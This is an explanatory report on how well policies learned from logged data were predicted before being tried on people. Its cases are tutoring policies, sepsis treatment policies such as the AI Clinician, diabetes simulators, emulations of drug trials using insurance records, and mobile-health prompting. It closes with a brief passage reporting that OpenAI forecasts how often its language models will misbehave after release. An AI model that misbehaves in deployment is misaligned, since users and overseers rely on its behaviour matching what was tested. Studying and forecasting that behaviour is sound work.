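The four candidate policies for the sixth semester were the expert policy and three learned ones. Standard estimators face a severe lack of overlap in this setting. If a policy makes one definite choice among three options on each of 12 problems, a student whose options were assigned at random would match all of its choices with probability 1/3¹², or one in 531,441, and the first five semesters had only 1,148 students.

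Gao and colleagues tried to improve the estimates by dividing students into four groups according to their early activity in the program. For each group, they added artificial records generated by a model of that group, estimated the value of every policy and selected the one with the highest estimate. In the sixth semester the program assigned the four policies at random, and 140 students completed all the problems and exams. The researchers judged each selection method by the results of the students who happened to receive the policy it would have chosen for them. This resembles the replay method at Yahoo, and the random assignment makes the comparison fair.

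Most standard estimators picked a policy that did better than the expert one but was not the best available. The new method found the best policy for the two largest groups, as the best of the standard methods also did. The two smaller groups produced the difference:

| | Students in the test semester | Average gain, policy chosen by the new method | Average gain, policy chosen by the best standard methods |
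|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed through the problems | 12 | 24.0 | −11.7 |
| Overused hints and made many mistakes | 6 | 31.7 | −19.9 |

These groups had 18 students in total, divided among four policies. In the smallest group, each policy had one or two students on average, so one student's exam result could change the conclusion. The 95% interval for the standard methods in that group ran from −72.1 to 32.4.

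The paper reports that the new method improved learning gains by 136% over the best results of the standard methods. Weighting the published group averages by the number of students gives an improvement of only about 48%, all of it from those 18 students. The paper also reports that the new method's estimates were closest to the measured gains, but it shows this comparison only on a graph. *Get a Head Start*, by Gao, Yang and Chi, reports a similar advantage for a nearly identical method in the same probability tutor. All three also worked on the larger paper, so its result is not independently confirmed.

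Using more data on each student did little to improve policy selection with the standard estimators. The researchers regrouped students using their activity on up to 11 of the 12 problems, but the selected policy was still not the best one in 50 of 55 combinations of estimator and number of problems.

### Why a count of successful policies is not a measure of accuracy

A search of the literature up to the end of 2018 found about 40 controlled experiments that tested learned teaching policies with real learners. In 21 of them, a learned policy significantly beat every alternative tested. Four found a benefit only for weaker students, four had mixed results, ten found no significant difference, and one found that the learned policy did worse than the alternative.

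These numbers measure how often learned policies won, not how accurately anyone had predicted the results. A team that forecast a 50% improvement and measured 5% would count as successful if the 5% was statistically significant. A correct forecast of a small gain could count as a failure if the experiment had too few students to detect it. In at least three of the experiments that found no significant difference, the researchers had relied on a single student model that overestimated the adaptive policy.

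Learned policies also showed an advantage more often when they were compared only with weak alternatives. About 70% of the experiments that found an advantage for at least some students compared the learned policy only with a random order of activities or another weak alternative. Among the other experiments, 35% did. In a few experiments, researchers had deliberately designed the alternative to perform badly, to find out whether the order of activities mattered.

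Success also varied with the task and setting. Learned policies won 11 of 14 experiments on word pairs and similar material, where each item is largely independent and psychologists have good models of forgetting. None of the experiments on ordering related topics, such as the parts of a mathematics course, produced a clear win. Only 3 of the 15 classroom experiments found a significant advantage for students overall. The share of wins would therefore change with the mix of subjects and settings, even if the accuracy of the forecasts stayed the same.

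The count also leaves out policies that never reached students. The same search found 19 papers with teaching policies learned from old data but never tested on anyone, and at least 23 more that used only simulated data. Those policies might have done worse than the ones researchers chose to try.

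## Have treatment policies learned from hospital records been confirmed in patients?

Treatment policies for sepsis, the main test case, have not been confirmed in patients. Since 2018, researchers have published several policies whose estimated results were better than those of doctors, but none of the leading ones has been tested in a published randomised trial that measured survival.

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ damage. Besides treating the infection, doctors keep blood flowing to the organs with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels to raise blood pressure. The best doses are uncertain, and practice varies widely. Hospitals can't assign doses at random as Yahoo did with news stories, so researchers have to learn from the doses doctors chose.

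### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

The best-known policy is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They developed it on records of 17,083 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital and tested it on records of 79,073 stays in 128 other American units.

The team divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour blocks and described each block by 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm grouped similar blocks into 750 states. Fluids and vasopressors each had five dose levels, including zero, which made 25 possible actions. For each state and action, the team counted how often patients moved to each of the other states, died or left alive. Survival scored 100 and death −100. In each state, the AI Clinician recommends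 the action with the highest expected score over the rest of the stay.

The team estimated the policy's value with weighted importance sampling, the self-normalised method that Egg used at Adyen. It built 500 versions of the policy, kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound on Boston patients outside the training data, and evaluated it on patients from the other hospitals. The median estimate for those patients was 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. On this scale, 84.5 implies that at most about 8% of patients would die, whereas 16.4% actually died in hospital.

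The paper claimed that the value of the AI's choices was "on average reliably higher" than that of the doctors' and that the model could improve outcomes. It also called for clinical trials. Later forecasts of the benefit vary. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to such advice, cites an estimate that these models could cut mortality from around 13% to around 5%. In the registry entry for a later study, Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, the developers forecast a relative reduction of 10%, which would lower a mortality of 16.4% to 14.8%.

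### Why long treatments leave so little data

A patient in intensive care receives many doses in a row, and importance sampling multiplies their weights, as it does for the choices in the fractions game. If the new policy always recommends exactly one dose at each step, a single recorded dose that differs from the recommendation makes the whole product zero.

If doctors gave the recommended dose 30% of the time at each of ten independent decisions, only 0.3¹⁰ of patients, or about 6 in a million, would receive it all ten times. A log of 10,000 patients would contain 0.06 such patients on average. Most logs of that size would have none, and if a log did have one, that patient's weight would be about 169,000.

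Real doses aren't independent, because a stable patient often gets the same treatment for hours. This produces more matches, but mostly among unusual patients. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) measured the problem on the Boston data with its own policy. Only about 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero, and they stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients throughout their stay. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote the paper, which appeared five months before their own.

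Plain importance sampling gave values far outside the possible range of −100 to 100. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate within that range, but the estimate still relies on the same patients. The AI Clinician's evaluation used a softened policy that took the recommended action 99% of the time and one of the other 24 the remaining 1%, so no patient had a weight of exactly zero. But if those 24 actions share the 1% equally, a treatment that differs from the recommendation still gives the patient a weight about 2,400 times smaller than a matching treatment with the same propensity would.

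### Which patients remain

The few patients whose treatment matched a policy may also be healthier than the rest. In one analysis by Gottesman and colleagues, the best policy appeared to be never giving fluids or vasopressors. The only patients treated that way were those whose doctors had seen no need for either.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed to a similar warning sign in the AI Clinician's own results, where a policy of giving no drugs had scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They argued that the flaw behind this result also favoured the AI. When a very sick patient dies despite good treatment, the death counts against the doctors, but the patient has almost no weight in the AI's estimate if the AI would have chosen differently.

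The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They agreed that the estimate for the no-drug policy reflects only the healthiest patients, but denied that this explains the AI's score. The AI recommends vasopressors more often than doctors gave them, whereas a policy that exploited the bias would mostly recommend nothing. This answers the simplest version of the objection, but it doesn't show that the patients whose treatment matched the AI's recommendations were typical. Showing that would require reporting how many of these patients there were and how ill they were.

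The reply reports that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. That shows some overlap for single decisions but not for whole treatments, because at 5% per decision, only one patient in 400 would match the policy twice in a row. The developers also ran their model with the doctors' own policy and got a mortality of 22.47%, almost exactly the real 22.5%. This is a useful check of the model, but it doesn't test the new policy.

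Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the system, which recommended no treatment for a patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours. Komorowski and colleagues reasonably objected that this was a different model, trained on different patients, and that one selected case proves little. But they conceded that the four-hour blocks were coarse. Within one block, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a doctor gives vasopressors. Averaging the readings may then make it look as if the doctor gave the drug to someone with normal blood pressure.

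Doctors also act on information that the records lack. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) gives the example of patients moved to comfort care, whose doctors stop vasopressors because they no longer expect them to survive. Unless the record labels this decision, it looks the same as withdrawing the drug on medical grounds. The AI Clinician's developers tried to exclude such patients by looking for people who died soon after their vasopressors were stopped, but a rule like this can only roughly identify why doctors stopped the drug.

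The recommendations can also depend on arbitrary modelling choices. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same data into 100 states several times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The resulting policies agreed with the first one on 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. When two policies recommend different doses for a patient, at most one can be the best, and the records do not show which.

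### Why lower mortality among matching patients is weak evidence

As further support, the 2018 paper reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the AI's recommendations and rose as the gap widened. This pattern is not evidence that following the advice saves lives.

In a hypothetical hospital, vasopressor dose has no effect on survival, and doctors give higher doses mainly to the sickest patients. A policy recommends a low dose for everyone.

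| | Low dose, matching the policy | Higher dose, not matching |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill patients | 720, of whom 36 die | 80, of whom 4 die |
| Severely ill patients | 40, of whom 16 die | 160, of whom 64 die |
| Overall mortality | 6.8% | 28.3% |

At both doses, mortality is 5% for the mildly ill and 40% for the severely ill. The matching patients do better overall only because most of them were mildly ill to begin with.

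Using real data, Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the dose patients were given and the dose a policy recommended. They did this for a learned policy, a random one and one that never treated anybody. All three curves had the same U shape, with the lowest mortality where the doses matched. For vasopressors, the curves were indistinguishable.

The AI Clinician's published figures point to the same problem. Doctors gave a vasopressor dose close to the recommended one 58% of the time. But they gave no vasopressor 83% of the time, and the AI recommended none 70% of the time, so the two must have overlapped at least 53% of the time. In at least nine in ten of the vasopressor matches, therefore, the doctor gave no vasopressor and the AI recommended none.

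The comparison also averaged the gap over each patient's stay. The developers acknowledged in their reply that a patient who got a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little would count as a perfect match.

### What followed the AI Clinician

Researchers at Imperial College London, where the project was based, next compared the AI Clinician's doses with doctors' judgement in *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal, 2020). Three consultants reviewed ten patient records and gave the doses they would choose, with a range of uncertainty. The AI's vasopressor dose fell outside all three doctors' ranges 23% of the time, compared with 3% for the dose in the record. For fluids, the figures were 10% for the AI and 13% for the record. The pilot was small, and an unusual dose isn't necessarily wrong, but the result gives little support for an estimate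 that implied a large gain in survival.

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four hazardous decisions, such as giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure. Doctors had made one of these decisions in 21,489 of 984,269 data points. The AI Clinician would have recommended one in 20,079, and a version retrained with penalties for such choices in 18,929. This is evidence that the system avoids some recognised errors more often than doctors do, though the doctors may have had good reasons that the data didn't capture.

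The same study estimated the value of the original AI policy at 99.5, the safer version's at 90 and the doctors' at 0. On the 2018 paper's scale, 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died of sepsis. Festor and colleagues caution that such values depend on how researchers define the reward.

Two observational studies were meant to bring the system into British hospitals. The first, NCT05287477, was to run it in "shadow mode" on 15 patients in two NHS Trusts, without showing the advice to the doctors on duty. A later stage would show clinicians the recommendations to see whether they accepted them. DecenTrialz's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* lists a start in March 2022 and an expected end in August 2024. The second, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, was to run the system at the bedside in four intensive care units, with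 64 participants including the doctors. Imperial last updated that entry in February 2023, and the registry lists the study's status as unknown. Neither entry reports survival results.

Neither study could have shown whether the policy improved patient outcomes. A passive study can test whether the software receives correct data in time, how often its advice matches doctors' decisions and whether it suggests dangerous doses. But if nobody acts on the advice, patients' outcomes still depend on the doctors' own treatment decisions. Showing doctors the advice doesn't solve this without a comparison group, and both studies had far too few patients. If 20% of patients normally die, a randomised trial would need about 12,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% relative reduction in deaths.

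The other published work with clinicians is about whether they accept AI. Micocci, Kettley-linsell and colleagues interviewed nine intensive care clinicians and nurses at three London hospitals for *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*.

Sepsis software has been used on a large scale for a different task, early detection. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of an alert system covering more than 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they didn't. The system doesn't recommend doses. The study compared patients by how their clinicians responded, so it shares some weaknesses with the comparison of matching doses.

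### The vasopressin study

A more recent policy covers only when to start vasopressin in septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis. Doctors usually treat septic shock with norepinephrine first and may then add vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), published in *JAMA*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned the policy from 3,608 patients in California and evaluated it mainly on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals.

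The rule covers only one hourly decision, whether to start vasopressin, which is much simpler than choosing among 25 combinations of doses. It still would have given vasopressin to 87% of the patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. In 2,362 patients, the rule recommended the drug and doctors also started it, but only 14% of these patients got it in the recommended hour.

Weighted importance sampling gave the rule an estimated advantage of 31 points, with a 95% interval from 15 to 52. The score combined deaths with blood pressure, organ failure, norepinephrine dose and a blood test, so the gain can't be converted into a number of lives saved. In a smaller group of 628 patients from the original Californian hospitals, the interval was −48 to 129.

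The researchers also found that the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions agreed with the rule, after adjusting for recorded differences between patients. All the patients received usual care, and the study compared care that happened to agree with the rule with care that didn't. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* incorrectly describes the result as an improvement on usual care, but it also quotes Natalie Achamallah, a critical care doctor, who says the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians.

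The study examined confounding more carefully than the 2018 paper had. Two tests designed to reveal a false association did not detect one. But an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it were linked to both agreement with the rule and mortality, with a risk ratio of about 1.46 for each. A doctor's impression of how a patient is responding could plausibly be that influential. The findings were also no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour blocks or gave every part of the score equal weight.

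Earlier randomised trials did not test this rule for timing vasopressin. They tested the drug itself and found no significant effect on mortality, according to *OVISS*, The Bottom Line's review of the study. Kalimouttou and colleagues say that bedside use requires randomised trials. The researchers plan to introduce the model in real clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*.

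### Sepsis policies in 2026

Researchers are still publishing new sepsis policies with estimates but no test on patients. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) rules out such a test and instead reports measures such as agreement with clinicians. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* (Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha, 2026) used three estimators, all of which rated its policy 2% to 7% better than the doctors. But their estimates of the doctors' own value ranged from 8.60 to 17.76. Unless the estimators use different scales, their results differ far more on existing practice than on the improvement.

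The estimator can also affect whether a difference between policies looks convincing. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compared always giving intravenous fluids with never giving them, using organ-failure scores (lower is better). One method gave 66.3 for always and 67.2 for never, with widely overlapping intervals. The paper's new method, which allows for treatments missing from the data, gave 62.1 and 68.6, with intervals that didn't overlap.

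*EHR-MPC* (2026), which tests its policy on simulated patients, argues that neither importance sampling nor simulation is enough on its own, and that agreement between them is stronger evidence. Agreement helps rule out errors that affect only one method, but not hidden confounding, which can bias both, as the simulated debt-collection business showed.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested how doctors use AI advice, after first evaluating a policy on the records of 6,928 patients. Using importance sampling, the study estimated that the AI did better than the doctors overall, by 2.97 points (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61). For patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems, it estimated that the AI did worse by 2.98 points, although that difference by itself was not statistically significant.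 A good average result can therefore hide poor advice in the cases where doctors most need help.

The team then gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six complex written cases each. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance.

| | Share of decisions rated optimal |
|---|---|
| Doctors without advice | 47.1% |
| Always following the AI's recommended treatment | 31.8% |
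| Doctors who saw the recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Doctors who saw only treatments to avoid | 42.9% |

The experts' ratings, like the hospital records, suggested that the AI did worse in complex cases. But doctors who saw its recommendation chose much better treatment than it recommended, partly because they often changed a poor recommendation to a similar but better dose. They also did better than unaided doctors, but that difference was not statistically significant.

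This experiment used decisions on paper and measured expert opinion rather than survival. Even so, it shows a problem with all the estimates described above, which assume that the policy makes every decision. In a hospital, doctors would accept some recommendations, adjust others and ignore the rest, so even a correct estimate of the AI's value could poorly predict how many patients would survive after its introduction.

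## Where have predictions about treatment been compared with trials?

Predictions about insulin doses and about choices between drugs have been compared with trials, but predictions for the leading sepsis policies have not. A simulator of type 1 diabetes correctly predicted little difference between two insulins, but it overstated the time patients would spend in the safe glucose range by at least 12 percentage points. Estimates from insurance records had a correlation of 0.82 with the results of 32 drug trials, though analysts usually knew those results in advance. Programmes that decide whom to prompt or call have shown real benefits, but those benefits have seldom been compared with a prediction.

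### Virtual patients with type 1 diabetes

People with type 1 diabetes have to inject insulin, but too much can lower their glucose dangerously. The UVA/Padova simulator calculates how a virtual patient's glucose changes after meals and injections. It treats the body as a set of connected tanks, with equations for how fast glucose and insulin move between them. Each virtual patient is a list of values for those rates, drawn at random from distributions that describe real patients.

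Schiavon, Visentin and colleagues (2020), in *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison*, added the long-acting insulin degludec to the simulator. In their model, a dose passes through three compartments under the skin before it reaches the blood. They estimated the rates from blood samples of 48 people, 46 of them men. The median rate from the last compartment into the blood is 0.0007 per minute, so half of the insulin in that compartment enters the blood in about 16.5 hours (ln 2 / 0.0007 = 990 minutes).

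In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator of people with diabetes in place of animal tests for the artificial pancreas, in which an algorithm reads a glucose sensor and controls an insulin pump. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (2026), the simulator had 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children, and modelled errors in the sensor and pump. Its developers designed the virtual patients to vary roughly as real ones do. Engineers could simulate a day of treatment in under two seconds and try extreme situations without hurting anyone. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* (2018) reports that nobody had used animals to design these algorithms since the FDA's decision.

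Animal tests are meant only to screen out unsafe or ineffective algorithms before human trials. A simulator can do this without predicting how well patients will fare. *Diabetes Technology* (2012) warns that performing well in the simulator does not guarantee performing well in people.

Schiavon and colleagues used the simulator to help plan a trial comparing degludec with another long-acting insulin, glargine. They gave each insulin to 100 virtual patients for 12 weeks, with morning or evening injections and two rules for adjusting the dose. The real trial, InRange, then randomised 343 adults. The table shows the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

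| | Glargine | Degludec |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, looser dosing rule | 67–73% | 67–73% |
| Simulated, stricter dosing rule | 79–81% | 80–81% |
| InRange trial | 53% | 55% |

The forecast of little difference between glargine and degludec was correct. AJMC's *CGM Suggests Next-Gen Basal Insulin Analogs Lead to Similar Time in Range in T1D* quotes the investigators' conclusion that glargine was not inferior to degludec. But the forecast was easy to make, because a trial in type 2 diabetes had already found more similarities than differences between the two insulins.

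Real patients spent about 46% of the time outside the range, far more than the 19% to 33% predicted by the simulation. Schiavon and colleagues had warned that virtual patients follow the dosing rule and meal schedule exactly, and that the simulation left out exercise and night-time snacks. InRange also admitted only people whose average glucose was fairly high, which may explain part of the gap.

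A test of a different simulator suggests that behaviour matters more than biology to these predictions. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* (2019) matched virtual patients to real ones by weight and insulin needs, then gave both the same meals, exercise and control algorithm. Their glucose results did not differ significantly, though that doesn't prove a close match. A forecast for daily life also has to predict what people will eat and whether they will take their insulin on time.

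### A learned dosing system for type 2 diabetes

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, built their patient model from data instead of physiology. They trained it to predict glucose using the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai, then used it to simulate treatment while training a dosing policy. On patients outside the main hospital, the glucose predictions were off by 2.28 mmol/L on average, more than a third of the width of the target range of 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L (70 to 180 mg/dL).

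Even accurate predictions would not show that the policy chooses good doses. Doctors give more insulin to patients with high glucose, so a model can learn to associate insulin with high glucose and still make accurate predictions on ordinary records. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* (2026) therefore proposes testing whether a patient model's predictions change plausibly when the dose changes. Wang, Liu and colleagues reported that patients did better when their doses were close to the recommended ones, but as with sepsis, those patients may have been easier to treat.

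The team's comparison with doctors was more informative. An expert panel chose doses for 40 past patients. The system's doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 0.95 for senior doctors and 1.27 for doctors with four to seven years' experience. The team then used the system to treat 16 patients for five days. The share of time their glucose was in the target range rose from 61.4% on the first day to 85.5% on the last, but there was no control group, and patients who enter hospital to improve their glucose control would probably improve anyway.

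*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) then reported a randomised trial in which 149 patients received doses from either the system or senior doctors. Over five days, time in range averaged 76.4% with the system and 73.6% with the doctors, an estimated difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to 8.0). The system therefore met the trial's criterion of being no more than six points worse than the doctors. Doctors accepted 98.9% of the system's recommendations, so the trial tested the policy with very little alteration, unlike the experiment with sepsis advice.

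The expert review had suggested that the system would do almost as well as senior doctors, and it did, but that forecast was about doses, not glucose. The only comparable glucose figure comes from Ying and colleagues' calculation of how many patients they needed. Based on earlier studies, they assumed an average of 80% in range, which was 3.6 points too high for the system and 6.4 too high for the doctors. This average from past studies was closer to the trial's results than the type 1 simulator's predictions were to InRange's, perhaps because hospital patients eat standard meals and nurses and doctors oversee their injections.

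### Copying a trial with insurance records

Most forecasts about drugs use records instead of a simulator. In target trial emulation, researchers take the protocol of a randomised trial and apply it to people who have already been treated:

1. Select people whose insurance claims show that they would have met the trial's entry criteria.
2. Find those who started either of the two treatments, and begin follow-up for everyone on the day they started.
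3. Match or reweight the two groups so that they are similar in age, illnesses, earlier treatment and other recorded traits.
4. Count the trial's outcome, such as heart attacks, over the same length of time.
5. Compare the resulting risk ratio with the trial's.

The second step prevents an error called immortal time bias. If an analyst counts survival from diagnosis and classes as treated anyone who later fills three prescriptions, everyone in the treated group must have lived long enough to fill the third, so even a useless drug appears to prolong life. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Swedish emulation of the IDEAL trial that got mortality ratios of 0.96 to 0.97, in line with the trial. Analyses of the same registry that allowed such timing errors reversed the association.

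The best-known test of the method is RCT-DUPLICATE, which used three American insurance claims databases to emulate 32 trials and reported the results in 2023. The correlation between the emulated and trial results was 0.82 overall and 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design the researchers could copy closely, although they defined that group after the main analysis. The project had also chosen trials that looked feasible to copy. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials and Their Non-Randomized Emulations* explains that the treatments, entry criteria and main outcomes had to be measurable in claims.

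Wang, Tang and colleagues collected a wider set of 106 comparisons, including most of those from RCT-DUPLICATE. Agreement was lower:

| | All 106 pairs | 62 closely matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Difference small enough to be chance | 79% | 87% |
| Emulated estimate inside the trial's 95% interval | 69% | 79% |
| Same verdict on statistical significance | 50% | 58% |

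The measures disagree because they define agreement differently. A small study with a wide interval easily passes the test for chance differences, even if its estimate is far from the trial's. The emulated ratios were on average only 3% lower than the trials' because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. In 41% of pairs, the two ratios differed by 20% or more. If a trial finds that a drug multiplies the risk of death by 0.85, an estimate 20% higher would be 1.02, which would indicate no benefit.

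These estimates still came much closer to experimental results than those for Facebook's advertisements. One likely reason is that most emulations compare people who started one drug with people who started a similar one for the same condition. Those groups differ less than people who saw an advertisement and people who didn't. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* (2021), which covers observational research in general, not just emulations, found "extreme" differences from trials in 43% of comparisons.

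Emulations did worse when the records lacked something that mattered in the trial. Insurance claims, for example, don't show drugs started in hospital. Patients in routine care also tend to stop treatment sooner than trial participants, so an emulation may miss a benefit that takes years to appear. Two emulations used records of American veterans, 98.8% of them men, to copy trials in which 66% were men, and both gave significantly different results from the trials. But the design features in the review's final model explained only about 10% of the variation in agreement, so careful design doesn't guarantee that an emulation will match its trial.

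### When the answer is already known

Emulating a trial involves many choices with more than one reasonable answer, such as which diagnosis codes count as a heart attack, how long a gap between prescriptions means that someone has stopped a drug, and which traits to adjust for. An analyst who knows that the trial found a ratio of 0.85 may keep revising these choices until the estimate comes close, perhaps without noticing. Wang, Tang and colleagues report that every emulation in their review came after its trial had been published. Their definition of a close match also uses hindsight, because it excludes trials whose benefits were slow to appear, and reviewers identified those trials from the trials' own results.

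Preregistration limits this freedom. Researchers publish their definitions and planned analysis before they look at the outcomes, so readers can see any later changes. Only 17 of the 49 studies in the review had a public protocol. *Real‐World Data and Real‐World Evidence in Regulatory Decision Making* (2025) notes proposals to register such studies routinely. Researchers can still write a protocol with the trial's result in mind, or leave a failed comparison unpublished. In the review, registered emulations did not agree better with trials than unregistered ones.

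Registering a protocol before the trial reports its results would solve more of the problem. RCT-DUPLICATE could have provided such cases, since *Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations* (2025) says the project selected ongoing trials as well as published ones. This is hard to reconcile with the review's statement that every emulation came after its trial, unless the ongoing trials had finished before the analysis.

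Wang, Tang and colleagues cite an analysis of 16 comparisons in which researchers had published an estimate from routine health records before the trial. For deaths, those estimates were on average 31% more favourable to the treatment than the trials' results (95% interval 3% to 65%). These older studies were not explicitly designed to emulate trials, so their errors may reflect weaker designs as well as the lack of a known trial result to aim for.

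### Choosing which mothers to call

The Indian non-profit ARMMAN sends automated health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, and staff can personally call only a few of them each week. ARMMAN's AI system, SAHELI, estimates how likely each woman is to listen next week with and without a call from staff. If a call would raise one woman's chance from 80% to 85% and another's from 20% to 50%, calling the second woman is more useful. To account for later weeks too, the system uses a restless bandit, a model in which each woman's engagement can change even if nobody calls her.

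*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate et al., 2021) found that calls chosen by a bandit model reduced drops in engagement by about 30% in a seven-week study of about 23,000 women in 2021. Two more studies followed in 2022, each using a model trained on data from the previous study, and the system's performance varied. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (2023) tried to explain this variation and found that a model with better overall predictions could lead to worse results.

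As with the player models for the fractions game, the extra accuracy may not matter to any decision. In the third study, staff could call 175 of 15,000 women a week. A model can become more accurate for thousands of women whom nobody would call, while wrongly ranking the few hundred near the cut-off. The researchers' new measure, which scores predictions by the choices they lead to, explained the results better. But they developed it after seeing those results, and three studies are too few to show that it would work for new ones.

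*Decisions and Deployment* (2026) reports that SAHELI has been in use since April 2022 and has reached more than 350,000 mothers, with significant improvements in health behaviour. *Beyond Listenership* (2025) examines those improvements in more detail. They are good evidence that the calls affect more than whether women listen, but they are less useful for judging forecasts, because the system predicts who will listen, not how much a programme of calls will change behaviour.

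### Prompts to brush and to walk

Oralytics, a programme for people at risk of dental disease, uses an algorithm that learns during the trial when to send brushing prompts. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, describe how the team planned for failures and monitored the algorithm once the trial began in 2023. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) reports that, after the trial, the team resampled the data to re-examine its design choices. The resampling shows whether a choice suited the participants, but it does not test a forecast made beforehand.

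Researchers have tested HeartSteps, an app that suggests short walks, in a series of trials since 2015. The first lasted 42 days and had 37 participants. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) explains that data from this trial helped the team choose variables and starting assumptions for the next algorithm, and build a simulator to compare designs for it. A design can rank first in that comparison even if the simulated step counts are wrong.

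In *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment*, Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a simulator could have predicted the later trials. They trained the simulator on the hourly steps of 1,507 volunteers in a national health study, and later added data from two HeartSteps trials in Seattle. Before each test, they gave a language model a description of the coming trial, had it predict how activity would be spread over the day, and adjusted the simulator to match. The table shows how far the simulated days were from the real ones (lower is better).

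| | Seattle trials, 2019–2021 | Southern California trial, 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| New simulator | 10.22 | 8.34 |
| Best simpler simulator | 9.65 | 8.62 |
| Real data from the previous group, unchanged | 8.45 | 9.24 |
| Real data from the trial itself | 7.93 | 8.30 |

The third row is a no-change forecast, which assumes that new participants will walk like the previous group. It beat every simulator for the Seattle trials. For California, where the participants were different and the pandemic had changed daily routines, the new simulator beat the no-change forecast and came close to the lowest achievable score. However, its simulated participants were too alike. On two measures of how much participants differ from one another, their spread was about 30% of the real spread, compared with 95% and 64% for the previous group's data.

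The researchers replayed finished trials, so the known results could have influenced them, as in trial emulation. The simulator also only had to reproduce how much people walked under the prompts they received, whereas choosing between prompting policies requires predicting how prompts change walking. After the team trained it on the California data too, suggestions reduced simulated weekly steps by 0.02%, or about 10 steps in 50,000. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the programme having little effect, but caution that the simulator may not capture the true effect of a prompt.

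### What biology, matching and randomisation each added

The diabetes simulator's equations made it possible to forecast how two insulins would compare in the daily lives of people with type 1 diabetes, which no trial had yet tested. Reweighting old records would have required enough people on both insulins. But the equations describe how the body absorbs insulin, and the forecast also depended on how people live.

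Trial emulation uses data from real patients, so the data already reflect snacks and missed doses. Copying a trial's design prevents errors such as immortal time bias, but it can't adjust for the unrecorded reasons a doctor chose one drug over another. Emulation also requires that enough people have already used a treatment, so it can't forecast the effects of new drugs.

HeartSteps sends suggestions at random with known probabilities, so hidden reasons don't influence whether one is sent. This lets researchers measure a prompt's effect on the people in one trial, but people in the next trial may respond differently. According to *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), the team designed the Seattle trials partly so that it could use their logs for off-policy learning before the next one. Researchers could also use those logs to forecast the effect of a new prompting policy, publishing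 the estimate before they run the policy.

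## Can the rate of misbehaviour of a language model be forecast before release?

OpenAI has begun to publish forecasts of how often its language models will misbehave after release. They have been roughly right for misbehaviour that occurs at least a few times in every 100,000 replies, typically off by a factor of 1.5. But in the one test where the forecasters hadn't seen the outcome, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. The worst forecast was 21 times too low.

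### Replaying old conversations with a new model

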